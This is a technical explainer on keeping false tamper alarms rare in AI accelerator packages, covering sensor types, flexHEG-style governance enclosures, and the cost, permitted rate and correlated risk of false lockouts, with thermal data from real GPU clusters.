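# Keeping false tamper alarms rare in AI accelerator packages

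## What package tamper sensors do and why a healthy chip can trip them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Its package is an assembly of several chips, fine wiring, solder and resin that supplies power and data and carries away heat. A tamper sensor measures a physical property of the package and raises an alarm when that property changes in the way that drilling, opening or rewiring the package would change it. Bank security modules and payment terminals have had tamper sensors for decades. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed them for accelerators, so that a regulator or a rival state could trust a chip's reports of its own use.

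A healthy accelerator changes too. Its package heats up when a job starts and cools when it ends, bending slightly each time. Over the years, the chip's transistors slow down and the package's resins absorb moisture. A sensor raises a false alarm when it reports tampering that hasn't happened. If the accelerator then refuses to work, its owner faces a lockout, which may be recoverable or permanent. A missed detection is real tampering that the sensor doesn't report.

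### The package from top to bottom

The cooler is at the top and is either a finned heat sink or a cold plate with liquid running through it. Below it, a thermal interface material (a grease, pad or soft metal) fills the microscopic gaps that would otherwise trap air. Some packages have a metal lid next, with a second layer of interface material underneath. In packages without a lid, the cooler presses on the bare silicon.

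The next layer holds the compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and beside them stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both rest on an interposer, a thin slab, often silicon, that carries the dense wiring between them. Tiny solder joints called microbumps connect the dies to the interposer, and a stiff resin called underfill surrounds the joints and shares their mechanical load. Larger bumps connect the interposer to the organic substrate, a laminate of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart for a circuit board. The board holds the voltage regulators and the connectors to the rest of the server.

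Silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts when heated, so the stack bends as its temperature changes. Engineers call this bending warpage. *ATMPlace* (2025), a paper on arranging dies in such packages, defines it as the difference in height between the package's highest and lowest points.

A sensor could go almost anywhere in this stack. A mesh is a dense pattern of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when it is cut or pierced. It could run through the lid, through the substrate, or around the whole board. Circuits on the compute die can also act as sensors, without adding a layer to the heat path.

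### What each family of sensor measures

The simplest sensors measure the resistance of a mesh. A drill that severs a trace breaks the circuit, and an attacker who bridges part of a trace lowers the resistance. But copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh from 25 °C to 85 °C raises the reading by about 24% without any tampering. Bypassing 1% of a trace's length changes the reading by only 1%. A fixed limit on the raw resistance therefore cannot distinguish this attack from normal warming. The sensor has to correct for temperature, with an error smaller than the change the attack causes.

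Capacitance is the other property mesh designers use. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a winding conductor embedded around an enclosure, whose capacitance changes when an intruder disturbs it. A conductive coating can serve the same purpose. Capacitance also changes when heat or moisture alters the insulation between the conductors, or when warpage alters their spacing. Petrie and Aarne also mention a radio option, in which a transmitter inside the enclosure sends out waves and a receiver checks that they reflect as they did before. Tests of the prototype they cite had so far used only metallic probes.

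The usual sensors on the die are delay circuits. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates whose speed depends on the supply voltage. A time-to-digital converter measures how far a signal travels along a chain of gates in one clock tick. Voltage glitches, laser pulses and electromagnetic interference all disturb that timing, but so do heat and age. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (2026) describes two wear mechanisms, bias temperature instability and hot-carrier injection, that weaken transistors over time, and do so faster at higher temperatures. It also attributes drift in circuit performance to thermal expansion mismatch between the bumps and the dies.

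A broader method measures the electrical behaviour of the whole package. All the dies share the same power wiring, which has an impedance, a resistance to alternating current that varies with frequency. Adding, removing or rerouting circuitry changes this impedance slightly. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) applies the method to an AMD FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. The device resembles an accelerator package in layout, with three logic dies on a silicon interposer and HBM alongside. One die holds 32 blocks, each with a circuit that draws current in pulses and a time-to-digital converter that records the resulting voltage ripple. The pulses step through a range of frequencies, and a verifier compares the resulting profile with a baseline profile stored from the untampered device.

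The interposer test compared two logically identical designs with 129 and 133 wires crossing the interposer, as a stand-in for probing. Other tests used a small malicious circuit hidden in a neighbouring die and a rerouted design on the die farthest from the sensors. The method distinguished the altered version from the original in each case, and a repeat measurement of the design without the malicious circuit stayed within the limit.

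That limit deserves a closer look, because it shows how a harmless change becomes an alarm. Monfared and colleagues use Welch's *t*-test, which compares two sets of readings:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of a set, s its standard deviation and n the number of readings. Monfared and colleagues treat any |t| above 4.5 as a real difference. With 1,000 readings in each set, as in the interposer test, and equal spread, the average has to shift by only about a fifth of a standard deviation to exceed that limit. With 10,000 readings, it has to shift by about a sixteenth. The test can detect that two sets of readings differ, but not why. A package a few degrees warmer than on the day of its baseline could exceed the limit with nothing wrong. Monfared and colleagues report no measurements at different temperatures or after ageing, so their work doesn't establish how often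 that would happen.

Variation between units can also cause false alarms. *PDNPulse* (2022), a related impedance check for circuit boards, found that chips from different production batches differ enough to trigger them unless the reference includes that variation. A separate baseline for each device avoids this problem but does not account for heat or aging.

A sensor that passively records temperature shifts is useful only if the manufacturer records its baseline after assembly. Every healthy accelerator goes through solder reflow in the factory, the heating step that melts solder joints, and a thief who desolders a chip applies much the same heat. A poster by Draper, an American engineering laboratory, presents such a sensor and plots its output against repeated reflow passes.

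### Evidence, response and the alarm threshold

An alarm's effect matters as much as its cause. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tamper-evident measures, which let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply afterwards, from tamper-respondent ones, which act on a detected attack. A seal that cracks when someone lifts the lid is tamper-evident, while a circuit that erases the chip's secret key when a mesh breaks is tamper-respondent. Stronger responses disable the accelerator for good, for example with antifuses, which are switches that a high voltage closes permanently.

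A false alarm causes fairly little trouble with tamper evidence, because an inspector checks the package and finds nothing, but with an automatic tamper response the accelerator acts before anyone inspects it. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verifying what a chip has done, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. They want a tamper response for promises about what a chip will do in future, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could otherwise break the enclosure and carry on.

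Tamper response usually relies on a battery-backed circuit that monitors the enclosure continuously, as Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe in their work on enclosures for circuit boards. The battery narrows the range of temperatures the device can tolerate, and saving its charge keeps the measurements coarse.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. It measures random manufacturing variations, for instance in the mesh of an enclosure, and derives a secret key from them. Drilling through the mesh destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, too slow for some attacks, so designers may want active sensing as well. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combined scheme in which the same circuitry derives the key at power-on and then switches to continuous monitoring. In a healthy chip, drift can move the measurements so far that the circuit derives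 the wrong key. An accelerator that needs the key to start will then fail to start, even though no alarm has gone off.

In all these designs, someone has to choose how far a reading may stray before it counts as tampering. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) uses power consumption to screen devices for malicious firmware rather than package damage, but the same arithmetic applies. With the threshold set so that 1% of honest devices trigger an alarm, the test caught 93.2% of tampered ones. At 5%, it caught 97.1%. If an inspector screened 10,000 honest devices and 100 tampered ones, the 1% threshold would give about 100 false alarms and miss about seven tampered devices, while the 5% threshold would give about 500 and miss about three.

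The trade-off gets worse as the attack gets subtler. In the same experiments, the two settings caught the faintest change only 53% and 70% of the time. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) describes a way to check circuit boards without a known-good specimen. The verifier sets a margin around the expected impedance, and a smaller margin catches smaller tampering. The method's ideal margin is zero, but on a package that heats, bends and ages, that would cause an alarm at almost every reading.

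Screening happens once per device, but a tamper sensor takes readings for years. At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading would produce about 315,000 false alarms a year on a single chip.

### Why governance proposals want an enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the most developed proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. States may want limits on AI development but will not accept them without proof that their rivals comply, and ordinary inspections would expose secrets. FlexHEG would put the accelerator in a protected enclosure with a second, auditable chip called the guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor could sign a statement such as "this model used less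 than a given amount of computation" without revealing how its developer trained it. It could optionally enforce rules, such as a limit on where the chip may operate.

The enclosure matters because someone who reached the signing key could forge any statement, and someone who cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit could ignore its rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the enclosure to wipe the secrets on both chips when someone tampers with it, with permanent disablement as an option. They also want the detection and response circuitry kept separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This separation protects owners against a government with a hidden off-switch. It also suggests that no remote operator could prevent or undo the effects of a false alarm, unless the designers add a delay or a way to recover.

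Governance of this kind is one of several reasons for tamper protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on accelerators that handle valuable model weights, because the data must be unencrypted while the chip computes with it. It lists erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering and leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's traffic, but also lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures as an available approach to verification. In a recruitment notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company TamperSec says it is developing such enclosures.

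Petrie and Aarne leave open whether the boundary should enclose a single chip, an accelerator board, a tray of several accelerators, a whole rack or something larger. A chip-scale boundary can be added early in the supply chain, and getting past it would probably take a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. A larger boundary is quicker to design, especially if it matches standard rack dimensions. But it encloses more parts that may need repair, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen it, for security. Spare accelerators inside could make up for a few failures.

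The same choice determines how many accelerators a false alarm can lock out. A sensor on one package can lock out one accelerator, while a sensor on a rack could lock out every accelerator in it. However, an air gap and a steel wall would shield the rack sensor from most of the heat and strain inside a package.

### Heat, compatibility and the missing number

Both flexHEG papers and the wider literature treat cooling as a main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts. They write that a boundary between the chip face and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. As a rough calculation, consider a plastic film 25 micrometres thick covering 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, typical of ordinary polymers. If all 1,200 watts crossed the film, it would add about 94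 °C to the chip's temperature. A material of the same thickness that conducts heat 25 times better would add less than 4 °C.

The cooler can instead go inside the boundary, but then the coolant has to cross it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight line of sight, with a radio sensor to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest pipes that pass through the boundary, or a sealed loop inside it that transfers its heat to a second loop outside.

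The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that tamper-proof enclosures are hard to fit because cooling and the high-bandwidth links between chips both have to pass through them. It describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. O'Gara and colleagues write that engineers have not yet tested existing techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips, and may have to use FPGAs as a substitute if chip designers do not cooperate.

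None of these works gives a figure for false alarms. Petrie and Aarne include "infrequent false positives" as number 19 of their 25 design requirements for flexHEG, but they don't specify a rate. They do give a rough guide for cost, suggesting that an increase of 1–2% might already be a significant burden in typical cases. O'Gara and colleagues warn that alerts that are rare on any one chip could still disrupt training in a cluster of thousands. The survey's section on anti-tamper hardware does not discuss false alarms.

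Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate measured in the field for a tamper sensor inside an accelerator package. Manufacturers of certified security hardware may have such data for their own products, but they publish little. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices were certified at the top level of FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, and neither of the two companies that sold them had disclosed much about the devices' tamper sensing.

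The closest measurement of false alarms on a GPU is for a different kind of alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for undeclared training in the current a GPU draws. Its main check wrongly flagged 0.6% of test samples while the GPU was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive time windows look suspicious, and the paper reports both the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm. A tamper sensor specification could use both measures. However, the monitor ran for only one day, and an accelerator has to run for years. Even if there were no false alarms in 24 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every eight hours at the usual 95% confidence limit.

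Anyone specifying a tamper sensor now has to reason from security modules and payment terminals for meshes, from other processors for on-die sensors, and from ordinary package reliability tests for heat and bending. These comparisons are imperfect. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the hardware-security literature deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts through a package of several dies. A false-alarm rate from a device that stays cool is probably too optimistic for an accelerator.

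## Working out what a false lockout costs and how rare it must be

Without a measured false-alarm rate, whoever specifies a tamper sensor can calculate how many false lockouts are acceptable by dividing the total loss the operator can afford from them by the estimated cost of one. The largest part of that cost often depends on the job the chip was running when it locked and has little to do with the chip itself.

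### The cost of one lockout

The expected cost of a false lockout is

C = uP + r(kS + JD) + W + I

Here u is the share of false lockouts that nobody can reverse, and P is the price of a replacement accelerator. An accelerator earns r dollars an hour. While a technician services the locked one, k accelerators stand idle for S hours. The interrupted training job runs on J accelerators and loses D hours. W is the cost of keeping spares, spread over the lockouts they cover, and I is the cost of investigating the lockout.

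Replacing a GPU after a false lockout could cost between $55,000 and about $70,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*, the bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, its newest data-centre accelerator. A full rack of 72 would cost them about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports the same GPU price from the brokerage Bernstein but a rack cost of $9.1 million, because Bernstein expects memory prices to rise. Bernstein lists each GPU's memory as a separate item worth about $15,000, which accounts for the higher replacement estimate.

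There seems to be no public price for repairing such a module, and a sealed enclosure may rule out repair anyway. The remaining variable, u, is largely a design choice. If the tamper response blows antifuses, u is 1. If the chip erases its key and the manufacturer can load a new one, u could be close to zero, provided someone can first confirm that the chip is healthy.

Losing an older chip does not cost much less than losing a new one. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found every GPU model it tracked renting for 9% to 143% more than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan for a server of H100s, a GPU two generations behind Rubin. That equals 40 months' rent at the highest rate SMM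 lists for the same server in the Yangtze River Delta, though SMM warns that one quote doesn't make a market price.

Rental prices give an estimate of the income lost while a GPU is locked out, but they vary a lot with the type of contract. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) lists August 2026 market rates of nearly $3 an hour for an H100 and $5.50 to $5.80 for a B200, the generation after it. The cloud company Nebius charges $8.50 for a B200 on demand from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 in March 2026. Estimates of the trend also differ, with iXBT's figures implying that B200 rents rose by about 15% between January and August, while Andreessen Horowitz puts the rise since January at 120%.

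The calculations below use $6 per accelerator-hour. An operator that would never rent out its chips might count depreciation instead. A $7.8 million rack written off over six years comes to about $2 per accelerator-hour, which would cut every idle-time figure below by about two-thirds.

A Rubin rack holds 18 trays with four accelerators each, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Pulling a tray to replace one locked accelerator therefore idles three healthy ones, and idling all four for a day costs about $600. NVIDIA links all 72 accelerators so that the rack acts as one giant GPU. If the software can't work around the missing tray, the whole rack sits idle, which costs about $10,000 a day.

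Those figures assume that a spare is on the shelf. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU and deliveries of new systems were slipping by months. If a tray of four accelerators waits 90 days for a part, the lost rent is about $52,000, almost the price of another accelerator.

Keeping spares is much cheaper. A fleet with 88 permanent false lockouts a year and a 90-day wait has about 22 replacements on order at any time, and 33 spares would cover demand about 99% of the time. They would cost $1.8 million, or about $4,100 per lockout over five years if they are worthless at the end. If a locked chip can return to service after three days, three spares are enough.

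In large training runs, the accelerators usually exchange results after every step, so a false lockout of one stops them all. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports timings from a cluster of 504 B200s, 480 of them used for training. An abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of training on average, and reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. The automatic restart system typically waited 11 minutes before trying again. Together that is about 1.7 hours on 480 accelerators, or roughly $4,900.

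At larger scale, the restart becomes the main cost. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarts at Meta took up to 10 minutes with about 98,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten them. Ten minutes on 100,000 accelerators is worth $100,000, not counting the work lost since the last checkpoint.

**Investigation.** Finding the locked accelerator should be quick. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Explaining a strange fault takes longer. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and those investigations lasted from several hours to several days. A false tamper alarm would probably take days to investigate, because somebody has to rule out an attacker. Assuming 40 hours of skilled work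 at $150 an hour, the investigation would cost $6,000.

| Cost of one false lockout | Recoverable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement accelerator | $0 | $55,000 |
| Tray of four idle for a day | $600 | $600 |
| Share of spare stock | $400 | $4,100 |
| Investigation | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Restart of a 480-accelerator job | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| *Total with that job* | *$11,900* | *$70,600* |
| Restart of a 100,000-accelerator job | $100,000 | $100,000 |
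| *Total with that job instead* | *$107,000* | *$165,700* |

Making lockouts recoverable cuts the cost by more than four-fifths when the job is small. For the largest jobs it saves only about a third, because the restart costs the same whether or not the chip survives. Better training software helps those jobs more. Salpekar and colleagues split a job into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of accelerators that each train a full copy of the model, so the others keep going while one recovers. This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which would cut the restart cost to about $30,000 plus the cost of the failed replica's time offline.

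### From a cost to a permitted rate

Reliability engineers express rare failures in FIT, failures in time. One FIT is one event per billion device-hours. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators running for five years accumulates

100,000 × 5 × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 billion device-hours

so a false-lockout rate of 1 FIT means about 4 false lockouts over the fleet's life. At 100 FIT there would be about 440, or 88 a year, and each accelerator would have a 0.44% chance of locking by mistake within five years.

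A requirement stated in FIT is stricter for the sensor than it looks. If a sensor takes one reading a second and any single bad reading can lock the chip, 100 FIT allows about one false alarm in 36 billion readings.

To get from money to a rate, let V be the purchase price per accelerator including its share of the rack, b the fraction of that price the operator will accept losing to false lockouts, and H the hours in service. The permitted rate per device-hour is

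λ = bV / (CH)

and multiplying by a billion converts it to FIT. At $7.8 million a rack, V is about $108,000. Materials, cooling and slower servicing will use up most of Petrie and Aarne's rough guide of 1–2% for added cost. Allowing 0.1% for false lockouts seems reasonable. For the whole fleet that comes to $10.8 million.

| Case | Permitted rate | False lockouts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, 480-accelerator jobs | 210 FIT | 910 |
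| Permanent, 480-accelerator jobs | 35 FIT | 150 |
| Recoverable, one 100,000-accelerator job | 23 FIT | 100 |
| Permanent, one 100,000-accelerator job | 15 FIT | 65 |

The rows for the large job assume the worst case, in which every false lockout interrupts it. A real fleet would run a mixture of work, so its permitted rate would be between 15 and 210 FIT. At 100 FIT, permanent lockouts in a fleet running one large job would cost about $73 million, or 0.7% of the fleet's purchase price.

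### Ordinary failures are far more common

These rates are tiny compared with the rate at which accelerators already fail. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes. A five-year average life is equivalent to about 23,000 FIT per link.

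Published failure counts from real fleets are in the same range.

| Fleet | Observed | Rate per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 419 interruptions in 54 days | about 20,000 FIT |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | about 12,000 FIT |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | one failure every 18 minutes | about 33,000 FIT |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 failures in 55 days | about 26,000 FIT |

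The Llama 3 count, which Lablup quotes, dates from 2024. Lablup's own data come from late 2025, and Salpekar and colleagues published the other two rows in 2026. The rate for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, so something besides size must explain the 18 minutes. The studies also count different things. Lablup's 17 include five cases such as a server that only ran slowly.

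Against that background, 100 FIT of false lockouts would add less than 1% to the interruptions a training team already deals with. But this comparison understates the harm of a false lockout, because many ordinary failures are mild. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that recovers jobs from faults that stop a process but leave the hardware usable. The paper cites ByteDance data in which 22.7% of failures cleared with a restart on the same machines, and a smaller study in which 73% did. A restart will not recover a locked accelerator, which at best needs someone with authority to release it.

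It is fairer to compare false lockouts with failures that need a repair, though public numbers for these are scarcer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures required the vendor's help. At 100 FIT, false lockouts would affect 0.007% of accelerators a month. IBM's rate is hundreds of times higher, even allowing for differences in what it counted.

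Meta's data also give a rough idea of how low a mature component's failure rate can be. Salpekar and colleagues attribute one of the 678 interruptions on 32,000 GPUs to a GPU's thermal interface or sensor. That is about 18 FIT, although a single event is consistent with anything from under 1 to about 100 FIT. A tamper sensor with the same rate would be close to the strictest row of the permitted-rate table.

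Failures also cluster on particular machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times that operators or the scheduler excluded a server from a large job. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs in a University of Illinois supercomputer and calculated that removing the most error-prone hardware would raise the average time between errors from 67 to 190 hours per server. False lockouts may cluster in the same way. One accelerator with a poor baseline could lock, pass inspection and lock again, so a specification that limits the fleet's average false lockout rate should also set how many false lockouts one accelerator may have before its owner can return it.

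### What an alarm proves when tampering is rare

For a regulator or treaty partner, a false lockout does a different kind of harm by making other alarms weaker evidence of tampering. Suppose someone tampers with one accelerator in the fleet of 100,000 and the sensor detects it. At 100 FIT, the fleet also produces about 440 false alarms over its five years, assuming each causes a lockout, so only about 1 alarm in 440 is real.

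Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let π be the share of accelerators that someone tampers with, d the chance that the sensor detects it, and f the chance that a healthy accelerator raises a false alarm in five years. Then

P(tampered | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If the probability of tampering is π = 0.00001, the detection rate is d = 1 and the false alarm rate is f = 0.0044, the probability that an alarm indicates real tampering is 0.0023, or 0.23%. An inspector who treated every alarm as proof of tampering would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

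The alarm is still informative. It raises the chance that a given accelerator is the tampered one from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 440, multiplying the odds by d/f, or about 230. That would be strong evidence in many other settings, but because the prior is so low, it justifies an inspection and little more.

A lower false-alarm rate would make an alarm more convincing. At 1 FIT, with the same single attack, about one alarm in five would be real. For an alarm to be more likely real than false, the rate would have to fall below about 0.23 FIT, which no affordable test could demonstrate before release. More tampering would also raise the share of real alarms. If attackers tampered with 100 accelerators, about one alarm in five would be real even at 100 FIT. The value of an alarm therefore depends on the amount of cheating, which nobody knows.

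The practical option is a further check, such as having an inspector examine the enclosure of every accelerator that raises an alarm. Suppose the inspector always recognises real tampering and wrongly reports it in 1% of untampered enclosures. If the inspector reports tampering, the chance that it is real rises from 0.23% to about 19%. For that chance to reach 95%, the inspector would have to wrongly report tampering in only about one in 8,000 untampered enclosures.

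The inspection also has to be independent of the sensor. If the bending that tripped the mesh also cracked a tamper-evident seal, the cracked seal adds almost no evidence of tampering. Voting between several sensors on one package has the same problem.

Better detection does little to make an alarm more believable. If the detection probability d falls from 1 to 0.9, the share of alarms that are real barely changes, because false alarms dominate the total. Missed detections still matter for security.

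### Many accelerators locking at once

The calculations so far assume that false lockouts are independent, but a fleet could meet any of these average rates and still have a disaster if many accelerators lock at once. At 100 FIT, 100,000 accelerators produce one false lockout about every four days. If lockouts are independent, three would occur in the same hour about once in 700 years. But the average is also 100 FIT if 440 accelerators lock in one afternoon and none lock for the rest of the five years.

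A specification therefore needs to limit both the average rate of false lockouts and the number of accelerators one event may lock. The second limit is harder to meet because ordinary events can disturb many sensors at once.

A coolant failure could cause many false lockouts at once. ServerNews reports that Supermicro began shipping Rubin racks in September 2026 with coolant distribution units rated at 1.8 megawatts. Bernstein puts each rack's power at 220 kilowatts, so one unit can serve about eight racks, or 576 accelerators. If the unit fails, all of them heat up together and may leave the temperature range their sensors can correct for. Locking all 576 once would exceed the five-year allowance at 100 FIT.

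Such events are probably not rare. Salpekar and colleagues attribute two of their 678 interruptions to system cooling. That rate suggests about 150 cooling interruptions among 100,000 accelerators over five years, although two events are a weak basis for a forecast. Most would be small, but even one that locks eight racks would be too many.

**Power events.** Cui and colleagues count eight system-wide outages in 855 days at the Illinois supercomputer, one of them caused by a tornado that disturbed the power supply. At that rate, a fleet would have about 17 full restarts in five years. Restarts matter especially for enclosures that use a PUF, because every accelerator must derive its key again, possibly from cold. In a fleet of 100,000, if one healthy accelerator in 10,000 failed each time, ten would lock per restart, which is a nuisance, but a failure rate of one in 100 would lock a thousand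 at once.

A firmware update that gives the tamper sensor a wrong temperature correction could reach every accelerator within hours. An update to the accelerator's power management could cause the same false lockouts without touching the sensor, by changing how hot the package runs or how quickly it warms up. Meta had a similar problem with a firmware bug that put storage drives into a read-only state. Partly because of that bug, failures in devices on the servers' main data bus went from negligible in one version of its cluster to 18% of interruptions in the next. Updating 1% of the fleet first, and waiting through several full heating and cooling cycles before updating the rest, would limit the loss to 1,000 accelerators.

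A bad production lot can make many sensors drift together, because packages made in the same week share resin, solder and assembly settings. For example, one lot's underfill may soften early. Operators also tend to install accelerators from one delivery side by side. Public data on how often accelerator lots go wrong seem to be lacking. The drift develops over months rather than minutes, so operators have a chance to notice it if they record lot numbers and compare alarms between lots.

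When one fault falsely locks many accelerators, the cost depends heavily on whether enough spares are free. Suppose a coolant failure locks 576 accelerators in a 100,000-accelerator job. If the operator has 576 healthy spares elsewhere, restarting the job once costs $100,000. If the manufacturer can release the locked accelerators within a day, their idle time costs another $83,000.

Without enough spares, the whole job waits, and leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $600,000 an hour. Waiting four hours for an inspector to release the chips would cost $2.4 million. Rather than wait for days, a sensible operator would reconfigure the job to run on fewer accelerators, which is also slow and error-prone. There may also be fewer usable spares than the official count. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers spare, nearly 5%, but operators often filled those spare places with servers they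 no longer trusted.

In simulations by Cui and colleagues, a month-long job on 800 GPUs needed 20% extra hardware as spare capacity if each recovery took 40 minutes, and 5% if it took five minutes. Recovering from a lockout that needs human approval could take far longer.

Splitting the job into replicas limits the damage only if the lockouts fall in a few replicas. With 20 replicas of 5,000 accelerators, each housed in one building, a coolant failure would probably stop one replica, costing $30,000 an hour. A bad firmware update that locked just 60 accelerators scattered at random would stop 19 of the 20 replicas on average. The limit on simultaneous lockouts should therefore be much lower for lockouts spread across the fleet than for those within one cooling loop or building.

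The limit is even stricter for permanent lockouts. Replacing 576 accelerators would cost about $32 million, three times the five-year allowance of $10.8 million, and replacing just three racks (216 accelerators) would also exceed it. On these figures, a tamper response that destroys the chip is hard to justify unless the designer can show that no shared event can trigger it.

The limit has to come mostly from how each accelerator reacts on its own, for instance by pausing in a recoverable state when its temperature is far outside the normal range. If a central counter blocked further lockouts once too many accelerators had alarmed, an attacker could cause a coolant failure, wait for the counter to fill, and open a package while the response was suspended. The counter would also need the kind of remote access to the tamper response that Petrie and colleagues want to rule out.

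## Recording what heat, bending and age do to a healthy package

For an accelerator to pause when its package leaves the normal range, someone must first record that range. The record has to cover everything an untampered accelerator goes through from manufacture to disposal, including a cold cargo hold and a technician removing the cooler.

### Temperatures and how fast they change

Under a steady load, the chip's temperature is fairly predictable. *ClusterBench* (2026) ran a matrix-multiplication test on 384 water-cooled H100s between January and July 2026 and recorded a median GPU temperature of 53 ± 2 °C. Air cooling allows a wider spread. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites measurements of 50–72 °C on air-cooled AI accelerators in production. It also reports that Nvidia's V100, a 2017 GPU, starts slowing itself down near 85 °C, which in practice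 caps its temperature.

Identical accelerators in the same server can have different normal temperatures. In a cluster of H200s, *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that GPUs at the back of the server, which receive air warmed by those in front, were up to 27% hotter. If a front GPU were at 60 °C, a rear one 27% hotter would be at about 76 °C. The two GPU dies in AMD's MI250 package differed by 5–10 °C, so a sensor at one end of such a package needs its own temperature reading.

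An HBM stack's temperature depends partly on heat from the neighbouring GPU, by an amount that changes with the workload. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC et al., 2026) reports a Samsung study in which heat from the GPU accounted for 13% of an HBM stack's total thermal resistance. The share fell to 5% when the stack's base die used three times as much power. HBM makers usually rate their stacks up to about 95 °C.

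Load changes cause the fastest swings. An H100 draws about 100 W when idle, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded 695 W during Linpack, a standard supercomputing benchmark. Training alternates between heavy computation and waiting for data from other accelerators. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), the resulting power swings repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds.

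The temperature swing depends on how long each pause lasts. Suppose cooling water arrives at 30 °C and a chip drawing 700 W settles at 53 °C. At 100 W it would eventually settle at about 33 °C, a swing of 20 °C. With the same drop in power, an air-cooled chip at 72 °C with air arriving at 25 °C would swing by about 40 °C.

A one-second pause is too short for the whole assembly to settle, although the die reacts quickly. A large GPU die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 600 W would heat it by more than 500 °C a second if no heat escaped. A cold plate of several hundred grams takes seconds to respond, and the substrate also lags. Just after a change in load, the die's temperature may therefore differ by several degrees from that of a sensor in the lid or substrate, and a correction based only on the die's temperature would be wrong.

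At one swing every ten seconds, an accelerator would go through about 16 million small swings in five years. Longer pauses cool the whole package. Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes across 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, if a job stopped completely at each failure, every accelerator would go through as many as 146,000 such pauses in five years. Splitting the job into replicas greatly reduces that number.

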